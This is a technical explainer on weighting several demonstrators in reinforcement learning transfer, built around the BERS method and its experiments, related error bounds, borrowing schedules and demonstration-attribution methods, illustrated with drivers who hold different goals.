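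Their experiment is a real example of an opposed pair. An agent moves left or right along a line, and the target task gives a reward of 1 in two zones. One source task gives −5 in those zones and another gives 5. Two more sources give 1 and −1 in different zones. Pooling the four equally cancels all the rewards, and the agent learned no good policy. An algorithm that chose the proportions settled at first near 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which reproduce the target's reward exactly. The agent also took longer steps in the −5 source than in the target, and once the algorithm began to account for where actions lead, it reduced that source's share to zero. It could still match the target's reward without that source, because proportions of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give the same reward.

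The theorem assumes that every task contributes samples from the same distribution of situations and actions. Recordings of drivers rarely meet this condition. Suppose the target has 0.65 on speed and 0.35 on safety, which a mixture of 0.75 hurried and 0.25 cautious matches exactly. The table compares what the learner would see if both drivers had driven both ways equally often with what it sees if each kept to their own way:

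| | Reward under the target | Average reward, same coverage | Average reward, separate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried way | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Cautious way | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

With separate coverage, every record of hurried or cautious driving carries the matching driver's reward, and the two ways of driving look equally good. As long as both drivers have some weight, changing the weights affects how often the learner sees each way of driving but not its average reward.

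In general, if a fraction *f*ᵢ of driver *i*'s records show some way of driving, her reward counts towards that way's average reward in proportion to *a*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, not *a*ᵢ. Each demonstrator in the BERS supply-chain experiment was a program trained in a different cost scenario, so their records probably favoured different routes. BERS can still compare their goals, but the learner trains on the recorded rewards.

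One remedy is to weight individual samples. *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that pooling samples without correcting for differences between tasks leaves a bias even with unlimited data. Its method weights each sample based on how likely the target task is to have generated it. This requires a model of the target task's rewards and dynamics, which is least reliable at the start, when the learner most needs the demonstrators.

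Mixing is also wrong when the learner copies actions. For example, the pooled copy of the hurried and cautious drivers did worse than the steady way. With the opposed pair, a copier would spend 74% of the time following either a driver who wants to go fast or one who wants to go slowly, although the target gives speed no weight and a driver with the right preferences is available.

### Error bounds for learning from several sources

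The BERS penalty resembles a term that appears in the theory of supervised learning from several sources. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, study a learner with a small trusted dataset and larger datasets of unknown quality. They measure the *discrepancy* dᵢ between source *i* and the target as the largest difference in average loss that any available predictor shows between the two. They then prove a bound on the target loss and choose the weights that minimise its main terms:

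Σ*a*ᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ*a*ᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of records from source *i* and λ sets the balance between the terms. The second term covers the luck of the sample. Suppose one source has 100 records and another has 900. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 make Σ*a*ᵢ²/mᵢ equal to 1/1,000, as if the learner had one dataset of 1,000 records. Equal weights make it 1/360, so much of the larger dataset goes to waste. The BERS penalty has the same squared weights, and its variances also fall roughly in proportion to the number of records, provided that the records are varied enough.

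The bounds differ in how they measure the mismatch. Konstantinov and Lampert use a weighted sum of each source's discrepancy from the target, so opposed sources cannot cancel out. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, and as λ grows, the weights become proportional to the amount of data from each source. *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation* (2023) also starts from a bound with this kind of sum. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the discrepancy between the target and the mixture of sources, which is similar to the approach in BERS. This discrepancy is never larger than the weighted sum, and it can be far smaller for a pair of opposed sources.

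However, the learner has to find the right mixture from limited target data. Mansour and colleagues prove that in the worst case this adds an error of the order of √(*p*/*m*₀), for *p* sources and *m*₀ target records, whatever algorithm the learner uses. Getting the same precision with twelve drivers as with three therefore takes about four times as much target evidence. They also consider choosing the mixture that most resembles the target sample and only then training on it, which is the order that BERS follows, and find that the guarantees are poor. (They compare distributions of data and not reward coefficients, so the criticism applies to BERS only by analogy.)

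Their own method trains a model on each of many candidate mixtures and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the target sample. With a tolerance of 0.1, their construction needs up to 900 models for three sources and up to about 7 × 10²² for twelve, so a company with twelve drivers could try only a small selection of the mixtures.

### How much to borrow in total

The result closest to BERS comes from Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*. They calculate the expected error of a model trained on target records and weighted source records, and find that the best shares minimise

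(squared distance between the mixture and the target) + Σ*a*ᵢ²*d*/*N*ᵢ,

where *d* is the number of parameters and *N*ᵢ the number of records from source *i*. This is almost the same quadratic programme, with the same guarantee of a unique solution. The main difference is that they measure distance using the Fisher information, which gives more influence to parameters that have a larger effect on the data. The plain distance in BERS gives a coefficient the same influence whether its feature varies widely or hardly at all.

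Their method, UOWQ, also determines how much the learner should rely on the sources in total. Dividing the minimum of the formula above by *d* gives *t*, and the sources together should count for as much as 1/*t* target records. A poor match increases *t*, which reduces the sources' influence. BERS has no equivalent, because its weights always add up to 1. A lone demonstrator gets a weight of 1 even if her goal is the opposite of the target's, and only a separate schedule limits how much the learner trains on her records.

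Suppose the company has 100 target records and 1,000 records from one driver, and the mismatch between the goals contributes 0.01 to *t* before allowing for sampling error. *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives each borrowed record the same weight as a target record and calculates how many to borrow. Its method borrows 100 records here, which cuts the expected error by 25% compared with using the target records alone. UOWQ uses all 1,000 records with a weight of 0.09 each and cuts the error by 48%. This illustrates the 2026 paper's theorem that discarding source data never helps if the learner can choose the weights freely.

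UOWQ also starts with all source weights at zero. It trains on target data alone for the first pass and then computes the weights, so it doesn't choose sources using an empty target estimate. BERS could do the same by waiting until the target estimate has moved clearly away from zero.

These results don't directly justify BERS. The calculation behind UOWQ assumes that the sources' parameters are already close to the target's, which rules out drivers with opposed goals. Its experiments were in image classification, where it improved average accuracy by 1.3% and 1.4% over strong alternatives on two benchmarks. Lazaric and Restelli study reinforcement learning, but their assumption about sampling fails when each source has only a limited number of samples, and they leave open whether a similar bound holds in that case.

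### Weighting by closeness or choosing one source

A simpler rule is to make each weight proportional to 1/(squared distance + variance), ignoring how the gaps combine. The table applies it to the same four examples, using the variances given earlier:

| Situation | BERS | Proportional to closeness | Single closest demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal better known | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1, 0 |
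| Aligned but uncertain | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.68, 0.32 | 1, 0 |
| Opposed pair | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0, 0, 1 |
| No target evidence | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0, 1 |

Weighting by closeness handles the opposed pair much better if the learner copies actions or if the drivers' coverage differs. None of the rules makes up for a lack of evidence about the target.

The weakness of weighting by closeness is that a goal's total weight grows with the number of drivers who share it. If ten drivers instead of one have the unrelated goal in the "aligned but uncertain" example, together they get 83% of the weight, and the aligned driver gets 17%. Under BERS the ten share 33%, barely more than the 32% that one driver gets alone, because they all miss the target in the same direction and the rule counts that gap once. This is a good reason for a company whose recordings come mostly from one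 kind of driver to prefer BERS.

Choosing a single source makes most sense when the learner reuses policies. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues store an optimal policy for each earlier task, along with the discounted feature totals it produces. For a new task, the learner scores every stored policy using that task's coefficients, and in each state takes the action with the highest score under any of them. If the scores are exact, the regret bound for Euclidean distance applies, using the distance from the new task to the closest earlier one.

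Only the closest task affects this bound, so adding a driver with a very different goal cannot make it worse. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends this type of bound to tasks that differ in dynamics as well as rewards.

The approach needs a good policy for every earlier task, whereas BERS can use records of failed attempts. It also cannot always find behaviour that lies between the stored policies. If it had only the hurried and cautious policies, it would miss the steady way, which a learner can find by correctly averaging the two drivers' rewards.

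Statisticians have developed a compromise between mixing sources and choosing one. In the *synthetic control* method, they estimate the effect of a policy on one place by comparing that place with a weighted mixture of places the policy did not affect. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in BERS, and *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) notes that they may not be unique. Abadie and L'Hour address this by adding a penalty, λΣ*a*ᵢ‖gᵢ‖², on the distance between the target and each place in the mixture. *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (2021) describes a penalty of this kind as a tie-breaker when several mixtures fit equally well. With the steady, hurried and cautious drivers, this penalty would give all the weight to the steady driver, whereas the BERS penalty gives each driver a third.

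*Direct and spillover effects of a new tramway line* (2020), which uses the method to study shopping streets, explains that λ sets a trade-off between the best mixture (λ near zero) and the single nearest match (very large λ). If this penalty replaces the one in BERS for the opposed pair, a λ of 0.05 gives the safety-only driver a weight of 0.6, and any λ above about 0.083 gives her all the weight.

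The tramway study chose λ by testing predictions for streets that the tramway had not affected. A company could similarly treat each of its drivers in turn as the target, hide most of her records, and see which λ gives the best results when it trains on the others. This would show how well mixing works among its current drivers, but a new route could require a goal unlike any of theirs.

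## Training on the weighted demonstrations

In BERS, the learner starts training before the weights are final. It practises the new task, trains on a mixture of its own records and the demonstrators', and revises the weights as it learns what the task rewards.

### The BERS loop

Before the target task begins, the learner trains the encoder and the demonstrators' regression heads on the recordings. It also needs starting weights, which could simply be equal. It then goes through these steps in every *episode*, meaning one run of the task, such as one drive:

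1. Take an action in the target task and store the step, including its reward, in the target dataset.
2. Decide at random whether to train on borrowed data. In episode *m*, the probability of doing so is *p*ₘ.
3. To borrow, draw one demonstrator, using the weights as probabilities, and take a batch of that demonstrator's records. Otherwise, take a batch of target records.
4. Train the policy on the batch, and go back to step 1 until the episode ends.
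5. After the episode, retrain the encoder and all the heads, including the target's, and solve the quadratic programme again.

If the hurried driver has a weight of 0.7, the cautious driver has 0.3 and *p*ₘ is 0.6, then 42% of the batches come from the hurried driver, 18% from the cautious driver and 40% from the learner's own attempts.

Gimelfarb and colleagues compare the borrowed records to an exploration bonus, because they contain experiences the learner might never have had on its own. Step 4 can use any algorithm that can learn from records of someone else's behaviour.

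### Why the borrowed share has to fall

The borrowed records contain the demonstrators' rewards, so training on them moves the learner towards the demonstrators' goals. If the borrowed records and the target records cover the same driving equally, a learner that borrows a share *p* of its training is in effect pursuing the goal

(1 − *p*) × target goal + *p* × mixed goal.

Suppose the target is the cautious goal and the only recordings come from the hurried driver. With *p* at 0.5, the blend gives speed and safety a weight of 0.5 each. The learner drives the steady way, which lowers its return by 0.8 over a long drive. The cautious way becomes the best choice only when *p* falls below 0.22.

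BERS therefore lowers the share in every episode. Gimelfarb and colleagues set it to 0.99ᵐ in one experiment and 0.95ᵐ in the other. In the example above, the share would drop below 22% after 150 episodes with the first schedule and after 30 with the second. Until then, the hurried driver's rewards would keep the learner from driving cautiously.

Lowering the share too fast wastes the demonstrations. The table compares the two schedules with a much faster one, which halves the share in every episode:

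| Share in episode *m* | Episode 10 | Episode 50 | Total borrowing, in episodes' worth of training | Part of it in the first 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ᵐ | 0.1% | almost 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.95ᵐ | 60% | 8% | 19 | 40% |
| 0.99ᵐ | 90% | 61% | 99 | 10% |

The fastest schedule borrows little, and it does nearly all its borrowing when the learner has the least evidence about the target and the weights are least reliable.

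Old data can also prevent an early collapse. Many learning algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the return from each action, and an *actor*, which chooses actions that the critic scores highly. When conditions suddenly change, the critic may overrate some actions. The actor then takes them and ends up in unfamiliar situations, where the critic is even less accurate. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "downward spiral". In more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, keeping old data made early learning more stable. The researchers gradually reduced its share to zero, because data from a simulator reflects the simulator's imperfect physics. BERS also reduces the share of old data, but because of a mismatch in the rewards rather than the physics.

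The best schedule varies from task to task. *ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 24 simulated robot tasks. The average score was 54.1 with no old data, 62.2 with a constant 10% share of old data, 56.3 with a constant 50%, and 59.0 when the share fell steadily from 50% to 10%. On three kitchen tasks, learners without old data scored about 10 or less, while those with a constant 10% scored between 38 and 52. The paper's own method, also called ROAD, uses the critic's estimates to adjust the share during training. It averaged 72.0 and had the highest score on 21 of the 24 tasks. The old data came from the same task as the new data, so these results don't show how a conflict between goals changes the best share.

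By these standards, BERS starts with a high share of demonstration data. Its *p*ₘ begins at 0.99 or 0.95, whereas *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a constant 50% among the common choices. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) compared four shares across six tasks, training 120 agents, and found that the best share was quite small. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) found that large amounts of old data could slow adaptation when the data fitted the new conditions badly. One reason for the high starting share in BERS is that its policy is not pretrained, so the first episodes also have to serve as pretraining.

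The BERS schedule does not depend on how well the demonstrators fit the target. A company could instead lower *p*ₘ faster when even the best available mixture is far from the target, but neither experiment tested this.

### Finding the minimum of a function

In the first experiment, the learner has to find the point where a mathematical function has its lowest value. There are no drivers or states. The function's value at each point serves as the reward, and data from other functions as the demonstrations.

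Gimelfarb and colleagues used functions of ten variables, each between −4 and 4. The target was the Rastrigin function, which in its standard form is a smooth bowl covered in ripples. The ripples create a local minimum near every point whose coordinates are all whole numbers, about 3.5 billion in all, and a search can get stuck in any of them. The three source functions were Rosenbrock, Ackley and the sphere, which is the same kind of bowl without ripples. The minimum is where every variable equals 1 for Rosenbrock, 0 for Ackley, and −2 for both the sphere and the target.

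The base algorithm was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate points and combines them to produce new ones. At each transfer, the learner drew a source function according to the weights and passed the search the best solution found so far for that function. Drawing the sphere could therefore give the learner the answer, so the experiment mainly tested whether BERS could identify which source to use.

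Over 20 trials, BERS came to favour the sphere after a few target values, and it did about as well as a learner that used only the best source. The other methods tested included equal weights, each source alone, no transfer, and UCB, a bandit rule that tries the sources and increasingly favours those whose solutions have helped. UCB also performed well, but BERS found the minimum in fewer iterations and its results varied less between trials. This is probably because UCB has to try a source to learn whether it helps, while BERS can use every target value to compare the functions.

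The method also worked when the target was one of the source functions. In another test, the learner minimised the Rastrigin function and the three source functions at the same time, with a separate set of weights for each function.

This experiment suits BERS because the source with the most similar values also has its minimum in the right place. A source can have the right minimum without having similar values. For example, adding 100 to every value of the sphere would leave its minimum in the same place but raise its coefficient on the constant feature by about 100. Unless the learner rescaled the values first, BERS would then treat the sphere as a poor match, even though its minimum would still be exactly the right solution.

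### Running a supply chain

The second experiment is closer to the company's problem, because actions now affect later days. A factory makes up to 35 units of a product per day and supplies six warehouses. Total demand averages 34 units per day, and the factory and each warehouse can store up to 50 units. Trucks carry up to four units and take a day to travel between any two places.

Every day, the learner chooses 44 numbers. One sets production, seven divide the factory's stock among the six warehouses and its own store, and 36 divide the warehouses' stock in the same way.

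The demonstrators' goals differ only in what the routes cost. Each unit costs 0.1 to make and sells for 0.6, so a full truck brings in 2.00 before transport if everything sells. Leaving out storage costs, the profit is:

| Cost of the route | Profit from a full truck |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.97 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | −1.00 |

The same delivery can therefore be very profitable in one scenario and lose money in another. Gimelfarb and colleagues had 10,000 records from each of three cost scenarios. They tested BERS on each scenario and on a fourth set of costs that matched none of them, running five trials for each. The base algorithm was DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions.

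When the target was one of the three known scenarios, BERS earned about as much reward as a learner that borrowed only from the best single demonstrator. It also soon earned more than the policy that had produced the recordings, so it met the aim of improving on its demonstrators.

In the test with new costs, no demonstrator had exactly the target's goal. BERS gave Scenarios 1 and 2 roughly equal weights, which is reasonable because the target's costs had something in common with both. The mixture earned substantially more than Scenario 2 or Scenario 3 alone, but Gimelfarb and colleagues do not say that it earned more than Scenario 1 alone. The result shows that BERS can avoid relying on a poor source, but it doesn't show that mixing two goals works better than choosing the best one. Avoiding a poor source is still valuable because a company wouldn't know in advance which scenario was best.

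### Policy reuse as a rival

One competing method in the supply-chain experiment was *probabilistic policy reuse*. The learner first trains a policy to copy each demonstrator. While practising the target task, it sometimes lets one of these copies choose the action and learns from the result. Zhang and Taylor (2018) describe an earlier method of this kind, Human Agent Transfer, which summarises the demonstrations as simple rules, such as a decision tree, and then reuses those rules.

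BERS did slightly better overall than policy reuse. In Scenario 1, both reached a similar level, but BERS earned more at the start. In Scenarios 2 and 3, BERS ended up higher. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that policy reuse suffered because it had to learn a policy from noisy demonstrations, whereas BERS can train on them directly.

This comparison doesn't show one advantage of policy reuse, which is that the learner learns only from the target task's rewards. The copied policies affect only which actions it tries, so a demonstrator with the wrong goal can waste the learner's time, but her rewards never enter its estimates. If the demonstrators were competent, the copies also let the learner start with better than random actions.

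The competing policy-reuse method dates from 2018, and stronger ones now exist. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) presents one that transferred policies much more efficiently than older methods in three fairly simple domains. That method has not been compared with BERS.

### Why prediction error picks the wrong records

The other rival, *prioritised experience replay*, performed poorly. It puts everyone's records into one store and trains most often on those that the critic predicts worst. The prediction error is

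reward + γ × (estimated return from the next state) − (estimated return from this action).

This works well when all the records share one reward function, because a large error then usually means the learner can still learn from that record. When the rewards conflict, the error can be large because the record comes from someone with a different goal.

Suppose a route costs 3.00 in the target task, so a full truck loses 1.00, and the critic has learned this correctly. One demonstrator faced the same cost, and her record gives an error of 0. Another, for whom the route cost 0.03, logged a profit of 1.97. If nothing else differs, his record gives an error of 2.97. The learner therefore replays his record and ignores hers, which is the opposite of what it should do. As it trains on his record, the critic's estimate rises. When the estimate reaches 0.485, halfway between -1.00 and 1.97, both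 records have an error of 1.485 and get the same priority.

Choosing the records with the smallest errors would not solve the problem. Early in training, the critic has learned mostly from the demonstrators, so its errors would be smallest on records from whichever demonstrator supplied most of its training data.

BERS compares rewards across whole datasets, so it can lower the second demonstrator's weight. But whenever it draws his records, it still trains on a profit of 1.97 for a trip that would lose 1.00. The learner could avoid this by replacing the logged reward with the target head's prediction of what the same step would earn in the target task. Then even a demonstrator with the opposite goal would provide useful records, as long as actions have the same effects everywhere. Replacing the logged rewards would also correct the average rewards when each driver has recorded only one way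 of driving. The predictions would be poor for steps unlike anything in the target data, so the learner would have to start cautiously. Neither experiment included this method for comparison, so it is unclear how much the demonstrator weights would add to it.

*One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) develops a related method with theoretical guarantees. It shows that reusing training targets from another task fails even when the tasks are similar, because each target includes an estimate of future return that depends on the original task. The method reweights the original task's data so that the remaining mismatch involves only a single step, and the learner can estimate that mismatch using data from the new task.

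### What the experiments leave open

Both experiments had three sources, whereas the company has a dozen drivers. The sources were mathematical functions and programs, so the experiments did not test recordings of people either. They also left several harder cases untested:

- **Opposed goals.** The cost scenarios disagree about which routes are worth using, but every demonstrator wants profit. None resembles Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, who wants collisions.
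- **Deceptive demonstrators.** BERS judges a goal by the logged rewards. Someone who logged exactly what the target would pay on almost every step, and a false bonus for jumping one red light, would look well aligned. Her high weight would then make the learner train on the false bonus more often.
- **Missing rewards.** Every record needs a reward. A company could fill the gaps with rewards that it had inferred from the drivers' actions, but the BERS variances would not include the errors in that inference.

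Gimelfarb and colleagues also measured only profit and function values in their experiments, not unintended behaviour, although they give it as a reason for choosing demonstrators carefully. Suppose every route to one warehouse costs 3.00. The most profitable policy leaves that warehouse empty, because every full truck sent there loses 1.00. Total profit doesn't show whether the company would accept this, and a higher profit could even be a sign that the learner had stopped supplying some customers.

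Learning the target task's goal may itself be dangerous. BERS pretrains the encoder and the heads but not the policy, so its first actions in the target task come from an untrained policy. This is harmless in a simulated supply chain, but on a real road, a learner that relies on observed rewards would have to crash to find out how large the crash penalty is on the new route. As and colleagues expect learning from scratch on a real system to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming". They trained their robots in simulation first, and people still had to supervise safety and reset the robots between episodes.

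A simulator makes crashes harmless, but it can't supply the target's rewards unless someone has already specified them. The company could instead add trusted drives with logged rewards to the target dataset before the car moves, and base the prior mean of the target's coefficients on stated preferences rather than setting it to zero. Both steps would also improve the first set of weights.

### Later work

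As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently repeated either BERS experiment, published a use of the method on a new problem or developed a direct successor. The evidence for it is therefore still the two experiments by its inventors. Gimelfarb's *Curriculum vitae* lists a 2022 doctoral thesis on which of several sources to trust, and later research on planning and on evaluating policies from existing data.

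One of BERS's main assumptions is that actions have the same effects for every demonstrator as in the target task. *Contextual policy transfer in reinforcement learning domains via deep mixtures-of-experts*, by Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, presents a companion method for sources with different dynamics, which learns which source behaves most like the target in each state. BERS uses the same weights in every state, so it cannot give a driver more weight on the motorway than in town.

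Other researchers have worked on parts of the same problem:

- *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measures how similar two tasks are by the difference in their rewards. It points out that one can check assumptions about this difference in practice, because rewards are observable.
- *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses behaviours learned under other rewards to calculate bounds on the target's returns. The learner can then rule out some actions before it tries anything, which could make exploration safer. The method does not yet handle continuous states and actions, such as those in driving.
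- *WOMBET* (2026) studies two tasks with the same dynamics and different rewards. It generates its own data from the earlier task, and it has only one source, so it does not need to choose between demonstrators.
- *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers the rewards of many tasks from actions alone and expresses them all through a small set of shared functions.

The last of these could supply what BERS lacks when recordings contain no rewards. But it assumes that every demonstrator follows the softmax rule with the same consistency, so it could treat a difference in skill as a difference in goals. Predicting behaviour in a new environment also requires a model of that environment's dynamics.

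## Checking the weights and acting when they stay uncertain

The quadratic programme returns a set of weights however poor its input estimates are. The company can run four checks before relying on those weights.

### Four checks on a set of weights

The first check is to train one car with the estimated weights and another with equal weights, then score both on target evidence that neither has used. If they do about equally well, the estimated weights have added nothing, perhaps because the drivers are much alike. If the car with equal weights does better, some of the estimates are probably wrong, or the drivers' goals don't reliably show whose recordings help. A third car, trained on the target evidence alone, shows whether the demonstrators help.

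These simple baselines can be hard to beat. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy for ten simulated tasks, with five demonstrations of each task and a pool of 4,500 demonstrations of other tasks. The policy succeeded 30.4% of the time with the whole pool, 30.9% with a random tenth of it, and 31.8% without it. Two published methods for selecting demonstrations did no better than the random tenth.

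The second check is to remove one driver at a time and solve the programme again, which takes almost no computing time. In the earlier example with the opposed pair, removing the slow driver raises the safety-only driver's weight from 0.26 to 0.89. A jump like that means some drivers had weight only because their goals cancelled out, which is risky if their recordings show different kinds of driving. The company can also retrain the car without each driver. If the car improves, that driver's recordings were making it worse. If it gets much worse, the result depends heavily on that driver.

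The third check is to rescale one driver's rewards. Suppose the target has coefficients of 0.65 on speed and 0.35 on safety. Without the penalty for uncertainty, the hurried driver gets a weight of 0.75 and the cautious driver 0.25. If the company multiplies the hurried driver's logged rewards by 10, her weight falls to 0.05, although her preferences haven't changed. A shift like this is a warning only if the units are arbitrary. If they are, the company needs to put all the drivers' rewards on a common scale before computing the weights.

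Multiplying everyone's rewards by 10, including the target's, should hardly change the weights, because all the distances and nearly all the variances grow in proportion. If the weights change noticeably, the prior still has a strong influence and the company needs more records.

The last check is to watch how the weights change as evidence about the target arrives. Suppose the learner estimates the target's speed coefficient as 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two coefficients add up to 1. The hurried driver's weight is then 0.5, but it would be 0.25 if the true coefficient were one standard deviation lower and 0.75 if it were one higher. BERS outputs only the 0.5, but the company can recover the range by drawing many possible targets from the posterior and solving the programme for each. Narrowing the range to between 0.45 and 0.55 would take about 25 times as much evidence.

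Some drift in the weights is normal in the first episodes, when the prior holds the target estimate close to zero. If the weights keep swinging after that, the encoder may still be changing its features, or two mixtures may fit the target about equally well. In the second case, the swings matter only if the two mixtures would train the car differently.

### Judging a demonstrator by results

All these weights come from comparing goals. The company could instead check whether a driver's recordings make the car better at the new route, whatever the driver's goal was.

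Argall and colleagues took this approach in 2009 with Demonstration Weight Learning (DWL), an algorithm that treats each teacher as a separate source of data and learns which to select based on how reliable each has been. They based it on *expert learning*, in which an algorithm keeps a weight for each adviser and adjusts it according to results. A simple rule of this kind would multiply a driver's weight by 1.2 after a good drive and by 0.8 after a bad one, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If two drivers start at 0.5 each, then after three good drives by one and three bad drives by the other, their weights are 0.77 and 0.23. In a simulated robot task, the teachers differed in reliability, and the weights that DWL learned improved the policy.

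A weight of this kind doesn't show why a source is good or bad. *Demonstration, Tactile Correction and Multiple Training Data Sources for Robot Motion Control* (Argall, Sauser and Billard) notes that a measure of reliability may reflect a source's quality, how well it suits the task, or both. The distinction matters only when the company moves on to another route. A clumsy driver will probably still be a poor source there, while a driver who had the wrong goal for this route may have the right one for the next.

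The learner also has to decide which source to try next. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. A common solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, one of the rivals in the function-minimising experiment with BERS. It chooses the option with the highest value of

average result so far + β × uncertainty about that average,

where β sets how much the learner explores. Suppose one driver's recordings have given an average result of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another's have given 0.45 with an uncertainty of 0.10. With β = 1, the scores are 0.52 and 0.55, so the learner tries the second driver again.

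Collecting results on a road is slow. If a car succeeds on about 75% of its drives, 25 test drives measure that rate with a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Running 25 test drives for each of a dozen drivers would take 300 drives and still wouldn't reliably separate a driver whose recordings lead to 80% success from one whose recordings lead to 70%. The results are also hard to attribute to any one driver, because a car that trains on several drivers in turn keeps what it learned from each.

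### Tracing success back to single demonstrations

*Data attribution* estimates how different training data would have changed a trained model. It can score hundreds of recordings using one set of test runs.

The quantity of interest is the leave-one-out effect, the change in performance when the learner trains without a given demonstration. Measuring it directly for 300 demonstrations would take 300 extra training runs. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate it from a single trained policy with an *influence function*, which calculates what would happen if one demonstration counted for slightly more in training:

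influence = −(gradient of the expected return)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the demonstration's training loss).

The second gradient, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which the demonstration moves the policy's parameters. The first gradient shows whether moving that way raises the return. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how strongly the whole dataset constrains each parameter.

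The learner can't calculate the gradient of the return directly, because the return depends on how the world responds. CUPID estimates it from test runs:

1. Train a policy to copy all the demonstrations. Run it several times, scoring each run as 1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in those runs, estimate how much each demonstrated action raised or lowered its probability.
3. Add up these effects for each demonstration, multiplying each by the score of its run.
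4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals, or add those with the highest totals from a new batch, and retrain.

One of the tests resembles the company's problem, because the demonstrations suited the old conditions better than the new ones. A robot arm had to tuck a bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up first. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Although CUPID had no successful run to learn from, it traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 runs. Another method, which scores demonstrations by general quality, did badly because it gave the pick-up demonstrations lower scores for being more varied.

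In another test, with books on a shelf, CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. The ranking of the demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 test runs on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. That many runs is enough because the ranking only has to put helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. It is less clear how many demonstrations to remove. On one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on another, removing almost any of them made the policy worse.

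Test runs can be dangerous as well as slow. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by scoring a policy on how well it predicts the actions in a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. One version trains policies on many random subsets of the data, then uses regression to estimate how much each demonstration adds to the score. A faster version calculates these effects by differentiating through training. Across 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL did 10% better than the best competing method. Even the faster version takes several times as much computation as training a policy on all the data.

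In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) also use held-out demonstrations, but they score each recorded moment only by the held-out moment it helps most. They reason that an example of picking something up is little help in judging whether a recording is useful for turning a screw. Their method, QoQ, improved success rates by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots over methods that select demonstrations by similarity.

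Jeong and colleagues' own method, PICKER, selects candidates without training on them. It runs an existing policy on the target demonstrations and the candidates and records the policy's errors. It then picks candidates whose situations the policy treats as similar to the target's and on which it makes errors in the same direction. If the car brakes too late on the new route and also brakes later than a certain driver did in similar traffic, her recordings will probably correct the fault. The table shows the results for the robot policy described earlier. RoboDrop, another competing method, compares training gradients during a short warm-up.

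| Data added to the target demonstrations | Success rate | Selection time per task, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | – |
| Whole pool | 30.4% | – |
| Random tenth | 30.9% | – |
| Selected by QoQ | 29.8% | 13.1 |
| Selected by DataMIL | 30.8% | 505.3 |
| Selected by RoboDrop | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Selected by PICKER | 35.3% | 2.1 |

When Dass and colleagues tested methods on the same ten tasks, DataMIL had the highest average, so the ranking depends on the set-up and on who runs the comparison. Jeong and colleagues adapted the code for the competing methods themselves. PICKER's lead over RoboDrop is about as large as the variation between training runs. In a larger benchmark with almost 30,000 candidates, every method and baseline scored between 17.6% and 19.8%. A company should therefore test any of these methods against a random selection of its own data.

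### What a success rate leaves out

The main advantage of judging demonstrators by results is that the robot can still learn from what a driver with the wrong goal does well. A courier heading for the other side of town may be the best at joining a motorway. BERS could give her a weight near zero, whereas an attribution method can keep the recordings of her joining one. Dass and colleagues found that a Tiago robot did better at its task after learning from selected demonstrations by other kinds of robot, although the pool contained none by a Tiago and none of that task.

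The disadvantage is that the method accounts only for what the company measures. CUPID scores each run as a success or a failure, so a car that arrives after jumping a red light scores the same as one that stopped. Suppose a copy of the hurried driver arrives on time in 23 of 25 runs and a copy of the cautious driver in 18. CUPID will favour the hurried driver's recordings, however short the gaps she leaves. DataMIL, QoQ and PICKER compare actions with trusted demonstrations, which can capture more than arrival times. But if none of those demonstrations includes a cyclist, the scores provide no direct evidence about how a car should pass one.

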